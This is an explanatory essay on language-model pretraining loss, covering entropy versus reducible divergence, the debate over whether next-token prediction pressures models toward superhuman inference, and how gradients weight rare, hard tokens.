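# Irreducible loss, rare hard tokens and the training pressure toward superhuman inference

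## What a language model's loss measures and which part can be reduced

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each piece of text that might come next. Developers train it in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, an algorithm runs the network over a very large corpus, mostly written by people, and adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of whatever came next in the corpus. A base model has had only pretraining. Given the opening of a document, it produces a likely continuation, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an approximation to the distribution of text from which the corpus was drawn. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model generates complete outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes the high-reward outputs more probable.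 In reinforcement learning on reasoning, the model writes out its working and earns the reward when its final answer passes a check.

Some researchers argue that pretraining keeps rewarding ability beyond that of any author in the corpus. Others answer that the error remaining in good models is mostly noise, or comes from text too rare and difficult to matter. Judging either claim requires knowing what the error is and how much of it a better model could remove.

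### Scoring a sentence

Language models process text as tokens, which are common words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In English, a token averages about four to five characters. The sentence "The food was bland." might split into five tokens. The table below scores the sentence using invented but plausible probabilities.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Loss in nats | Loss in bits |
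|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 3.00 | 4.32 |
| food | 0.01 | 4.61 | 6.64 |
| was | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.74 |
| bland | 0.02 | 3.91 | 5.64 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Whole sentence | 0.0000015 | 13.41 | 19.35 |

The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token with probability 1 has zero loss, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so at the fourth position it doesn't matter how the model divided the other 98 percent between "delicious", "cold" and everything else. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the five losses add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole sentence. Their average, 2.68 nats per token, is the cross-entropy loss. Pretraining lowers this loss over a corpus of, typically, trillions of tokens.

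The two loss columns differ only in the base of the logarithm. Natural logarithms give nats and base-2 logarithms give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The total loss in bits is also close to the size of a compressed file. Arithmetic coding uses a model's probabilities to compress text, and the file exceeds the total loss by at most two bits, a standard result that Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) use in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*. The example sentence would fit into 21 bits, provided the recipient has the same model, while its 19 characters take 152 bits in plain text.

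Loss per token is an awkward quantity to compare, because a model with longer tokens has more to predict at each step. Researchers therefore often convert it to bits per byte, a byte being the eight-bit unit in which computers store text. The formula, as *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives it, is

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss in nats per token ÷ ln 2).

For the example, this is (5 ÷ 19) × (2.68 ÷ 0.693), or 1.02 bits per byte. An English letter takes one byte, so this is also the number of bits per character. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so the per-character figure for Chinese would be about three times the per-byte figure.

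The choice of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can change the loss per token considerably. *Parameter Golf* (2026) reports about 2.4 bytes per token for a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and about 3.7 for one of 8,192. Two models with those vocabularies that both reach exactly 1 bit per byte would have losses of 1.66 and 2.56 nats per token, although they predict equally well. Tokenizers with larger vocabularies differ less on English. The five in the *Megrez-Omni Technical Report* (2025) range from 3.78 to 4.28 bytes per token on English, but only from about 2.7 to 2.8 on computer code. A loss in nats per token is therefore hard to interpret unless the tokenizer and the kind of text are also given.

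### Entropy plus divergence

Even an ideal model would have some loss. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) gives the example of "The food was", which could reasonably be followed by "delicious", "expensive" or "bland". Suppose writers choose "delicious" half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities has a loss of 1 bit when "delicious" comes next and 2 bits otherwise, for an average of 1.5 bits. A model that instead gives "bland" a probability of a half and the other two words a quarter each has an average loss of 1.75 bits. Better training could remove the extra 0.25 bits, but no model could average less than 1.5 bits here.

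The general version takes two lines. Write p(y) for the true probability that token y comes next in a given context, and q(y) for the model's probability. For any token,

−log q(y) = −log p(y) + log [p(y) ÷ q(y)].

Averaging both sides over the tokens that really occur, in their true proportions, turns the left side into the model's expected loss. The first term on the right becomes the entropy of the next token, a measure of how spread out the true probabilities are. The second becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, which measures how far the model's distribution lies from the true one. Averaged over all contexts, this is the equation from which Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, start:

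expected loss = entropy of the next token given the context + KL(true distribution ‖ model's distribution).

The entropy term does not contain q, so changing the model cannot alter it. This term is the irreducible loss, or entropy floor. The divergence is the reducible loss, which is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

The "true distribution" is a useful idealisation. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, describe it as the range of continuations that human writers would choose, with their frequencies. Nobody can count those frequencies for a context several hundred words long, because such a context normally occurs only once. A loss of 3.9 nats on "bland" may therefore come from the model misjudging the sentence or from the writer making an unusual choice, and Arora and Goyal point out that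 one cannot tell which from the corpus alone. Telling them apart requires some outside judgement of what was predictable.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that a calibrated model's reducible loss equals the information about the next token that the context contains and the model's prediction leaves out. A model is calibrated if the tokens it gives a 70 percent probability come next 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A predictor that ignores the context and always gives each token its overall frequency is perfectly calibrated but leaves out all of this information. Real base models are close to calibrated. When the same researchers recalibrated 45 publicly available checkpoints (saved versions of models), the loss fell by less than 0.34 percent. The reducible loss of such models is therefore mostly information they fail to extract, whether because they lack factual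 knowledge or because they reason poorly.

A modest fall in total loss can also hide a proportionally large fall in the reducible part. Arora and Goyal ask why ten times more training data barely lowers the loss yet visibly changes what a model can do. They answer that most of the loss is entropy, and that under the scaling law they use, the excess above entropy roughly halves when both the data and the model grow tenfold. This assumes that the constant term in the fitted formula is the entropy of text.

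### What a person could predict, and what no person could

The dispute over superhuman inference involves human ability, but the split between reducible and irreducible loss does not depend on it. The loss therefore needs to be divided further according to who could avoid it.

In the sentence "I rolled the die and it came up four," the context before "four" leaves six equally likely numbers, so no predictor can achieve an average loss below log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits. Much ordinary text has a little of this unpredictability, because writers choose freely between near-synonyms and decide on a whim what to mention next.

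Other tokens are hard for a weak model but easy for a person. Arora and Goyal use an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Any adult can tell that the councilmen feared violence, so for that reader the entropy of the answer is zero. Language models of around 2016 gave roughly equal probability to the councilmen and the demonstrators, which means a loss of log 2, or one bit, all of it reducible. Ordinary documents don't usually contain such questions, but a model that picks the wrong referent will also tend to mispredict the sentences that follow.

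Some tokens are determined by the context even though no person could work them out. For example, a chess website might show a position with seven pieces and add "White forces mate in 83 moves." The position and the rules of chess determine the number 83, and computers have tabulated the exact outcome of every ending with seven pieces or fewer by working backwards from checkmate. No grandmaster could find the number by thought alone, since some of these wins take more than five hundred moves. If the website copied the number correctly, the entropy at "83" is zero and the whole loss there is reducible, but only by superhuman inference, which means working out from the context something that no human could.

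The loss on most real tokens combines these parts. Suppose a weather report lists the day's pressure and wind readings from forty stations and then gives the next day's high in Oslo as 21 degrees. Any reader could avoid some of the loss on that number by using the season to guess a high between 15 and 25. Only a machine could avoid more of it, by running a numerical simulation on the readings to narrow the range to a couple of degrees. Nobody could avoid the loss from the remaining uncertainty.

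Predicting a token better than any human could is a much stronger condition than predicting it better than the text's author could, and the two are easily confused. Suppose a patient writes on a forum about months of exhaustion, darkening skin and a craving for salt, and ends with "the doctors finally told me it was Addison's disease." The patient did not infer the diagnosis and could not have, but an endocrinologist reading the post would probably have guessed it by the third symptom. A model that gives "Addison" a high probability has outdone the author at this token and matched a competent specialist. Such cases are common because authors often report what they were told, looked up or measured, without inferring it themselves. Predicting things an author could not have worked out is therefore weak evidence of superhuman inference, which would require outdoing the best-placed expert, given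 plenty of time.

### Settled by the context and still out of reach

Computers can solve the chess ending, but some tokens have zero entropy given their context and still can't be predicted with any feasible amount of computation. Encrypted text is the standard example. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, consider messages intercepted from an opponent. By Shannon's definition, the messages are highly informative about the opponent's plans because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they look like noise to a reader with limited computing power.

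Mazor and colleagues turn this into a theorem about next-token prediction. They start from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can tell from coin flips. Their text consists of the generator's 2n-bit output followed by the n-bit seed that produced it. All the randomness comes from the seed, so the text's entropy is n bits. A predictor with unlimited computing power could achieve that loss by discarding every seed inconsistent with the bits so far until only one was left, after which it could predict the rest with certainty. The theorem shows that an efficient predictor's total loss is at least nearly 2n bits when n is large, about twice the entropy. If the seed comes first, the entropy is the same, but an efficient predictor can run the generator on the seed and predict the remaining 2n bits exactly.

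The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Modern cryptography depends on this assumption, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which would resolve the best-known open problem in computer science. Greater intelligence does not make such functions feasible to reverse, at least on ordinary computers. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a request to decrypt a message, where even a system with superhuman capabilities is subject to the laws of computational complexity.

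In the equation above, the loss on a decrypted message counts as reducible because the context determines the token, but no training run will reduce it. Xu and colleagues address this by defining the floor relative to a set V of permitted predictors. Their "V-entropy" is the lowest expected loss that any predictor in V can reach. If V contains every possible function, the V-entropy is Shannon's entropy. If V is smaller, such as all programs that run in a reasonable time or all networks of a certain size, the floor is the same or higher.

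The lowest loss a model can reach depends on its training data as well as its computing limits. If an obituary gives the birthday of someone no other document mentions, the date is fixed, but a model that has not seen the obituary can do little better than spread its probability over 365 days, at a loss of about 8.5 bits, however capable it is. Kalai and colleagues derive a related bound on what models generate. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in a corpus appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthday facts wrong.

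The ordering of loss floors that Xu and colleagues prove holds only where one set of predictors contains the other, which is not the case for people and neural networks. A network can have a lower average loss on web text than any person, because it has read far more, and still fail to predict tokens that a child would predict. The constant in a scaling-law fit also does not automatically equal the entropy, because it is extrapolated to infinite size from models of one kind, trained in one way. It would also include the loss from anything such models could never learn at any size.

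## The dispute over whether predicting text demands more than its authors could do

A common argument holds that training on human text limits language models to human ability, because the models learn to imitate people, and imitating people never requires an ability that people lack. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputed this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, posted on LessWrong in April 2023. A person can write any words and the result is human text, but a predictor has to give high probability to the particular words that person wrote. Yudkowsky argues that this can take much more intelligence than writing them.

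### Text that is easier to write than to predict

Yudkowsky's simplest case is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The page's author chose the primes and multiplied them, but the model sees the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict the primes. People can easily factor 91 into 7 and 13. For primes of several hundred digits, nobody knows a method that would finish on an ordinary computer, and Yudkowsky concedes that GPT will not succeed with primes of any significant size. Some products between these extremes are impractical for people to factor but easy for computers. A person who tried one prime per minute as a divisor could need several years to factor the product of two eight-digit primes, while a laptop needs less than a second. Several million primes have eight digits, so a model that cannot factor the product loses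 roughly 20 bits when predicting the first prime. A model that could factor it would avoid that loss through inference that is superhuman in the strict sense.

His other numerical example uses hashes. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string that looks random, and cryptographers treat it as one-way. If a page prints each hash before its original phrase, the model has to predict the hash before seeing the phrase, then recover the phrase from the hash. Suppose the phrase is one of a trillion equally likely phrases and the hash is 256 bits long. The phrase determines the hash, so the entropy of the pair is only about 40 bits. A model that cannot reverse the function loses 256 bits on the hash and about 40 more on the phrase. If the page printed the phrase first, a model that can compute the function would lose only about 40 bits in total. The theorem by Mazor and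 colleagues about pseudorandom generators relies on the same asymmetry.

Yudkowsky uses the hash example to separate predicting text from producing text that passes as human. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that tries to tell the generator's output from real data. The generator could choose a phrase, hash it and print both, and the second network would find nothing wrong even if it could compute hashes. One commenter on the post explained why next-token training wouldn't teach a model to do this. The model would have to choose its phrase before printing the hash, and its choice would almost never match the one on the page. With a trillion possible phrases, a model that could try a thousand of them would include the right one on one page in a billion, which would lower its loss by less than a millionth of a bit per page on average. Giving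 every hash character the same probability is practically as good and requires no hashing.

Both examples prove that predicting a text can require more ability than its author had. They are much weaker evidence about what models learn, because such lists make up a tiny part of the web and no amount of training could teach a model to predict many of them.

### Reports of events and measurements

Writing that reports what happened is a more ordinary source of difficult tokens. The results section of a scientific paper states a measurement, and a news story may describe an event that nobody could have foreseen. The model has to predict an outcome that the writer only had to observe. Yudkowsky credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with the general idea that learning to predict text means learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow".

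A newsletter article, AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), discusses an example from Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. Doctors who don't understand a new disease write down each patient's history, including that of a bat farmer who comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. To keep getting better at predicting the word "fever", a model would eventually need a theory of the disease, which the doctors lack.

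A model can achieve part of that gain without any theory. If 80 percent of coughing bat farmers go on to develop a fever, a model that has only counted cases gives "fever" 80 percent and has an average loss of 0.72 bits. To do better, it must identify which patients will not develop a fever, and the notes may not contain the clues. An epidemiologist who read the same notes could also count the cases and might well find any clues. As with the Addison's diagnosis, a model could therefore predict better than the authors without surpassing the best-placed expert.

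Some evidence exists on how much of the news human experts can foresee. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability they gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, professional forecasters on the website Metaculus beat that baseline by 0.13 points, while prediction markets on sports beat it by only 0.04. A calibrated forecaster who always gave the likelier answer 86 percent would match the Metaculus professionals and lose about 0.58 bits per question, compared with 1 bit for always answering 50 percent. Nobody knows how much of that 0.58 a better forecaster could remove. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in May 2026 the leading AI models were approaching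 the combined forecast of Metaculus's ordinary users but were still far from the professionals. Those models also had training beyond pretraining, so even a superhuman score would not show that text prediction had produced the skill.

### Human errors, haste and invented words

Yudkowsky also argues that models learn to predict human errors, which differs from being error-prone. He compares a good predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to reproduce his mistakes on stage. In the longest critical reply, Jan Kulveit, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, answers that the simplest way to predict a person's systematic errors is often to run the same faulty process, which need not take more ability than the person had. Random slips are more like lottery numbers, and trying to predict them would waste a system's limited resources.

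Yudkowsky also points out that people may spend days on a text, while the model has to predict each token in one pass through its layers. A model that did this well would be far faster than the writer, but it would not necessarily infer anything that people can't, since the writer did produce the text, given days to do it.

Yudkowsky's last example is a person who makes up nonsense words: "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." He imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps after reading everything the speaker ever posted on social media, and gives "mongo" a 20 percent chance of coming next. He says GPTs are not at this level. That mind would lose 2.3 bits on the word, while a guesser who gave it one chance in a million would lose about 20. How much of the difference is reducible depends on what the context reveals about the speaker. A web page rarely includes its writer's life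 history, so for a model that sees only the page, most of the difference is probably irreducible. Kulveit objects that a mind that could do this belongs among "weird and incomprehensible Gods", and he expects a merely intelligent system to spend little effort on made-up strings.

### Whether "harder" is the right comparison

Yudkowsky concludes that, as a matter of mathematics, the training task is harder than being a human, and infers that GPTs would be unlikely to end up thinking the way humans do. Kulveit agrees that human intelligence is not the limit for next-token prediction, but he rejects the comparison because part of what brains do is predict their sensory input. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain adjusts itself whenever its predictions fail. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* calls this a close though inexact analogue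 of next-token prediction. Perfectly predicting everything a person might see would be as unlimited a task as perfectly predicting text. Kulveit mentions a friend who analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider, which requires a predictive model of vast numbers of particle collisions. If people already face an unlimited prediction task and end up with human intelligence, we can't infer how intelligent a learner will become from the difficulty of its task. Kulveit looks instead at the learner's architecture and how the learner allocates limited resources.

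Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the narrower claim that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. One of his supporters restated this in terms of the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the weights lowers the loss fastest. On this reading, the examples show that a model with roughly human abilities would still lower its loss by getting better at inference, however far away the minimum is. Another supporter pointed out that people don't perform their own tasks perfectly either, so there is no particular reason for an AI trained on those tasks to stop at human competence. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant this. The supporter added that the same is true of practically any task, including calculating digits of pi. The claim is therefore hard to dispute, but it isn't specific to text.

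The hash example fits the gradient version badly. A small weight change toward reversing a hash function does not measurably reduce loss, because a half-learned reversal predicts no better than chance. By contrast, a model that becomes slightly better at recognising which patients will develop a fever has a slightly lower loss on each medical record. Yudkowsky's clearest examples therefore provide the weakest gradient for training. Reports of events provide a stronger one, but they also contain much more noise.

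"Human level" is not a single point at which to measure the gradient, either. As a follow-up comment in the thread noted, GPT-4 modelled the writing of a whole population, which no person could do, yet needed more examples than a person to learn a pattern. The thread also contains an offer of a million dollars to anyone who proves P ≠ NP in the next five minutes, with the remark that nobody will have become cleverer by trying. The comparison with training pressure is fair for problems where a failed attempt reveals nothing, but less fair for pretraining as a whole, which adjusts the weights over trillions of predictions, many of them partly right.

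### Rock-paper-scissors with an encrypted move

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that GPT is a predictor and that in the limit it would become much smarter than a human. But he doubted that the difficulty of the task meant much when models stop so far short of that limit. He wrote that reaching GPT-4's loss on its own task is probably much easier than matching a human at the human task.

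Christiano illustrated this with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which a player receives the opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. In practice, the sender mixes random padding into the message, because otherwise the player could encrypt all three moves and see which one matched. Even with padding, the encrypted message determines the move, so a player with unlimited computing power would win every round. Christiano says playing this game perfectly is in some sense much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

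Suppose that a program trained on this game wins 33 percent of the time, the same as random choice. Its loss in predicting the opponent's move is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, all of which is reducible in principle but not in practice. If the opponent plays rock 40 percent of the time and the other moves 30 percent each, the program will soon learn to play paper and win 40 percent of its rounds. It will have learned something about the opponent's habits but nothing about cryptography, and the difficulty of perfect play will not have influenced what it learned.

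The game is an extreme case, because nothing lies between an easy statistical regularity and an infeasible decryption. Text contains many problems of intermediate difficulty, such as the fever and the eight-digit primes, and a better model might solve some of them. Christiano's argument shows only that we can't infer how many of these problems a model will solve from the difficulty of the perfect solution.

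Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or by predicting what a human would say, a question that the loss function cannot settle. He proposed asking the model directly how a news story will turn out, then having it continue the writing of a person who is reasoning step by step about the same story. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps that people take. Christiano expected each method to do better in some respects, because models have tacit knowledge about news that people lack. A model that relies on copied steps might still outperform every individual by combining more knowledge or taking more steps, but each step would be one that people already know how to take.

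Christiano thought copying would stop mattering in the limit, because the human's steps would give a strong enough predictor only a little extra computation. He expected AI to transform society well before then, which leaves the question to experiment. According to another comment in the thread, GPT-4 had probably learned some algorithms because they helped it predict people, and others because human text already reflected them.

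### What a perfect model of the web would write

The essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus, makes a related case for strong pressure. It distinguishes the predictive model from the characters that appear when someone samples text from it, much as one might distinguish the laws of physics from the objects that obey them. Janus argues that the upper bound on learning is "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum", meaning roughly everything that the documents together imply about the world, rather than the ability of the most capable author in the corpus.

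In August 2025 the researcher Beren Millidge disputed the conclusion that scaling up pretraining would lead to superintelligence. He argued that pretraining brings a model closer to the distribution of web text, which contains no superintelligent behaviour. A better approximation might even make such behaviour less likely. A model could generalise beyond its data for a while and then stop doing so as it fitted the data more closely, as children say "goed" before they learn "went".

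Millidge's main example is the prompt "The solution to alignment is:", where alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Even if a model somehow had the solution, printing it would be a bad prediction, because people regard the problem as unsolved. Presenting the prompt as a textbook from 2050 doesn't help much, because such text on today's web most likely comes from a discussion of prompting or a very odd forum. Training a model to answer questions changes the text it predicts, but it still predicts an answerer who is not omniscient. Millidge argues that the best prediction and the true answer match for a long time but eventually differ.

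The argument is strong for problems that nobody has solved, but it does not cover every context, as Yudkowsky's list of primes shows. A perfect model of the web that read a product on such a list would continue with the correct factors, although no author had factored anything. Perfect prediction also requires superhuman answers wherever authors knew the answer for a reason that the preceding text does not show, for example because they built the problem from it, measured it or waited to see what happened.

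Predicting chess games can require an ability that a model's own play doesn't show. Chess databases often give a game's result before its moves, so a commenter argued that a good enough predictor would play superhuman chess if prompted with a win for White. Suppose that in some position 10 percent of players find a strong move, after which White wins 60 percent of the time, and the rest play an ordinary move, after which White wins 45 percent. Among the games White won, 13 percent contain the strong move. A predictor given that result should therefore raise the strong move's probability from 10 to 13 percent, which requires accurate estimates of both moves' strength, perhaps more accurate than the players' own. This adjustment lowers its expected loss on that move by about 0.006 bits. When sampled, the model would still play the ordinary move 87 percent of the time.

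Millidge leaves open whether a model could infer the mental processes behind human writing and so go beyond the text. He thinks models may already hold discoveries that prompts fail to draw out. He also argues that even a perfect reasoner would be limited, because many explanations can fit the same body of text and a model in pretraining cannot run an experiment to choose between them.

### Rewards in place of predictions

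A third position makes the dispute less important. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's post wrote that the abilities of a model trained only to predict human text had become an "academic" question by 2024, because developers were applying so many other training methods. Millidge likewise thinks the hopes once placed in scaling pretraining have moved to other things, chiefly reinforcement learning.

Pretraining and reinforcement learning reward different things. If a forum post contains the line "17 × 24 = 418", pretraining raises the probability of 418 because the writer put it there. Reinforcement learning with an arithmetic checker raises the probability of the correct answer, 408, regardless of what people on the web tend to write. Reinforcement learning can therefore reward answers better than any in the corpus. For the same reason, a chess engine trained to win games can surpass the human champion,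 whereas a model trained to predict human games must also assign probability to human mistakes.

Millidge describes reinforcement learning as repeated prediction on data that the model itself keeps updating. Reinforcement learning can take a model past human ability on tasks where answers can be reliably checked, but it provides no training signal for abilities that nobody can judge. Some easily checked tasks also remain out of reach. For example, anyone can check whether a phrase produces a given hash, but a model that never finds the right phrase never receives the reward.

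Even if Yudkowsky's claim about the gradient is right, most of the pressure towards superhuman ability could come from reinforcement learning. Frontier systems have been trained with both text prediction and reinforcement learning, so their abilities alone don't show which was responsible.

### Measurements that would separate the positions

Yudkowsky, Kulveit and Christiano all accept that the prediction objective doesn't stop rewarding improvement at human ability. The questions they leave open depend partly on quantities that researchers can try to estimate, starting with how much of a good model's remaining loss is reducible. If almost all of it is entropy, better inference can lower the loss only slightly, however hard perfect prediction would be. Strong pressure toward superhuman inference is at least possible if a large part is reducible.

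It also matters which tokens hold that loss. A model may lose bits on facts it has not memorised, or on easy inferences that it gets slightly wrong across millions of ordinary sentences. Removing those losses would improve its predictions without requiring inference beyond human ability. Yudkowsky's argument depends on reducible loss on tokens like the fever or the eight-digit prime, where a model would predict better by working out something that the best-placed person could not.

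Even there, training has to be able to reach the loss. A skill must improve predictions while the model has only partly learned it, and it must come up often enough to affect the weights. Reversing hashes fails the first condition, and evaluating chess positions may fail the second on a corpus mostly about other things. Finally, Christiano compares direct answers with imitated human reasoning. If a model's best predictions come from the imitated reasoning, its lower loss may reflect better use of steps that people already take.

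## How much gradient a rare, difficult token contributes

Pretraining changes the weights by following the gradient of the loss, so the model develops an ability only if the gradient moves the weights toward it. The gradient at the model's output has a simple form, which explains why the model may learn nothing from a token with a high loss.

### The gradient at the output

For every token k in its vocabulary, the model computes a score z(k). The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

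q(k) = exp z(k) ÷ Σ exp z(j), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

If token y comes next, the loss is −log q(y), which equals −z(y) + log Σ exp z(j). To get the gradient, differentiate with respect to z(k). The first term contributes −1 if k is the token that came next and 0 otherwise. The second contributes exp z(k) ÷ Σ exp z(j), which is q(k) again. So

gradient on z(k) = q(k) − 1 if k came next, and q(k) if it did not.

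Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) use this expression for a single-layer model in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*. The expression holds for any network that ends in a softmax. Training moves each score against its gradient, which raises the score of the token that came next and lowers all the others. These changes are very small if the model had already given the right token a probability of 99 percent.

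The table gives the gradients for the earlier example, "The food was", when the model's probabilities for the three possible next words are exactly right.

| Token that came next | How often | Gradient on "delicious" | Gradient on "expensive" | Gradient on "bland" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| expensive | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| bland | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
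| Average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each occurrence of a token moves the scores, but these movements cancel on average once the model's prediction matches the true distribution. If token k comes next with true probability p(k) and the model gives it probability q(k), the expected gradient on its score is q(k) − p(k). For example, if the true probabilities are 0.5 for "delicious" and 0.25 for "bland", but a model predicts 0.25 and 0.5, the expected gradient is −0.25 on "delicious" and +0.25 on "bland". Training then raises the score of "delicious" and lowers that of "bland".

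A single gradient doesn't show whether the token was unpredictable or the model could have worked it out. Suppose the model gives 2 percent probability to the token that came next. The gradient on that token's logit is −0.98 whether the token was the number on a ball drawn at random from fifty or the answer to a solvable puzzle. Over many random draws, the gradients push toward different numbers and cancel out, so they add noise to training but no consistent direction, however large the loss. The puzzle's gradients push toward the right answer every time it appears.

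The gradient on a weight inside the network is the sum of these output errors, each multiplied by the weight's effect on the corresponding score. If the errors average zero in every context, the weight's average gradient is also zero. The average gradient can also be zero when large errors in different contexts cancel.

### Frequency times saving

An ability lowers the average loss by f × s, where f is the fraction of tokens that require the ability and s is the average reduction in loss on those tokens, in nats.

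The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose one token in 100,000 requires a difficult inference, and a model that can make it assigns the right token a probability of 90 percent instead of 0.6 percent. This lowers the loss on that token by 5 nats and the average loss by 0.00005 nats. If the model's reducible loss is 0.16 nats per token, the ability accounts for about 0.03 percent of it, too little to see on a plot of the loss. Yet a corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains 150 million examples, which would take a person 285 years to study at one a minute without breaks.

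The 0.03 percent share is a reason to doubt that pretraining teaches rare inference, while the 150 million is a reason to expect that it does. Some evidence suggests that the share alone doesn't determine what a model learns. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) compared language models of the same size trained on 10 million and 100 million words. Words that occurred equally often in both corpora, and so had a ten times smaller share of the larger one, were on average learned better from the larger one. The rest of the text apparently helped the models learn more from each rare word. These corpora were small, though, and knowing a rare word is very different from making a rare inference.

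The share matters when abilities compete for room in the network. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) analysed a simple network that learns many prediction tasks at once through a shared layer. They proved that the best layer of a given width keeps the features with the highest "utility", the task's frequency multiplied by what the feature contributes to the task. This is the same product as f × s. A narrow layer leaves out the lowest-utility features even with unlimited data.

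They then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text mixed with examples of two made-up tasks. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden ordering, and the other was modular addition (adding as on a clock face). At the lowest frequency, a model saw about one example every ten batches, or some 5,000 in the whole run. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. On modular addition, only larger models that saw the task frequently learned to solve pairs that were absent from training.

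These results give some support to the idea that a larger model is under more effective pressure to learn rare things, because it has already learned the common ones. They provide less evidence about difficulty, since each example was only three tokens long. Huang and colleagues also caution that they didn't test larger models or extreme frequencies.

### Large savings on few tokens, tiny savings on many

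An ability that helps a little almost everywhere could contribute the same 0.00005 nats. The most plausible candidate is working out who is writing and what that person knows.

Suppose writers fall into two equal groups, and one group picks "whereas" over "while" 60 percent of the time while the other group does so 40 percent of the time. A model that can't distinguish the groups gives each word a probability of 50 percent, and its average loss on this choice is 0.693 nats. A model that infers the group from the rest of the text averages 0.673. The saving is only 0.02 nats, but if choices like this came up at one token in 400, they would reduce total loss by as much as the rare inference.

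The writer's knowledge matters in the same way. A reporter who knows how a trial ended may describe the defendant a little differently from the first paragraph onwards. A model that is sensitive to the wording could predict the verdict without weighing the evidence, and it would also predict many of the words leading up to it slightly better.

Most readers can tell within a few sentences whether a writer is a doctor or a patient, but nobody reliably combines hundreds of faint cues across a long document. A model that does so lowers its loss somewhat with each cue. Superhuman inference might therefore develop on ordinary tokens, without any of the hard puzzles that dominate the dispute over Yudkowsky's post.

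Small, frequent errors also produce a larger gradient than a rare, large error with the same loss at stake. For small errors, the loss saved grows with the square of the error in the probability, while the gradient grows only in proportion to the error. In the "whereas" example, the probability is off by 0.1 at one token in 400, an average gradient of 0.00025 per token. In the rare inference, it is off by nearly 1 at one token in 100,000, an average of 0.00001. The gradient from the ordinary tokens is therefore 25 times as large, but only for weights that already respond to the kind of writer. For any other weight, the gradients from the two groups of writers have opposite signs and cancel.

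Experiments with labels provide evidence that knowing the source of a text lowers the loss. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial text generated from formal grammars and found a substantially lower loss when each document began with information about its source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put web addresses before real documents and reached the same performance with up to 33 percent faster pretraining, but did not explain why. Neither result shows that models infer the source without a label, and part of the gain comes from information in the label that a document's opening words don't contain. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that current systems can identify the source from a single sample when asked directly, but those systems have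 had much additional training after pretraining.

It also isn't obvious where the remaining reducible loss is. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that frequent words account for almost 70 percent of the total loss in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, compared with roughly 48 percent in one with 160 million. If that loss is reducible, better inference has plenty of room to lower it on ordinary tokens, but most of it may well be entropy.

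### Rare signals in a noisy average

Each training step averages the gradient over a batch of text. If a batch in the illustrative run has ten million tokens, it contains about 100 examples of the rare inference. Suppose, as a worst case, that all the other tokens push on the same weight just as hard but in random directions. Their pushes add up to about √10,000,000, or 3,200, times the size of one push, while the rare examples add up to only 100 times, so the step is almost entirely noise.

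Over the whole run, the signal grows relative to the noise, because aligned pushes add up in proportion to their number and random ones only in proportion to the square root of their number. After 15 trillion tokens, the weight has had 150 million pushes in the right direction and a random sum of about 3.9 million, so the signal is nearly 40 times as large as the noise.

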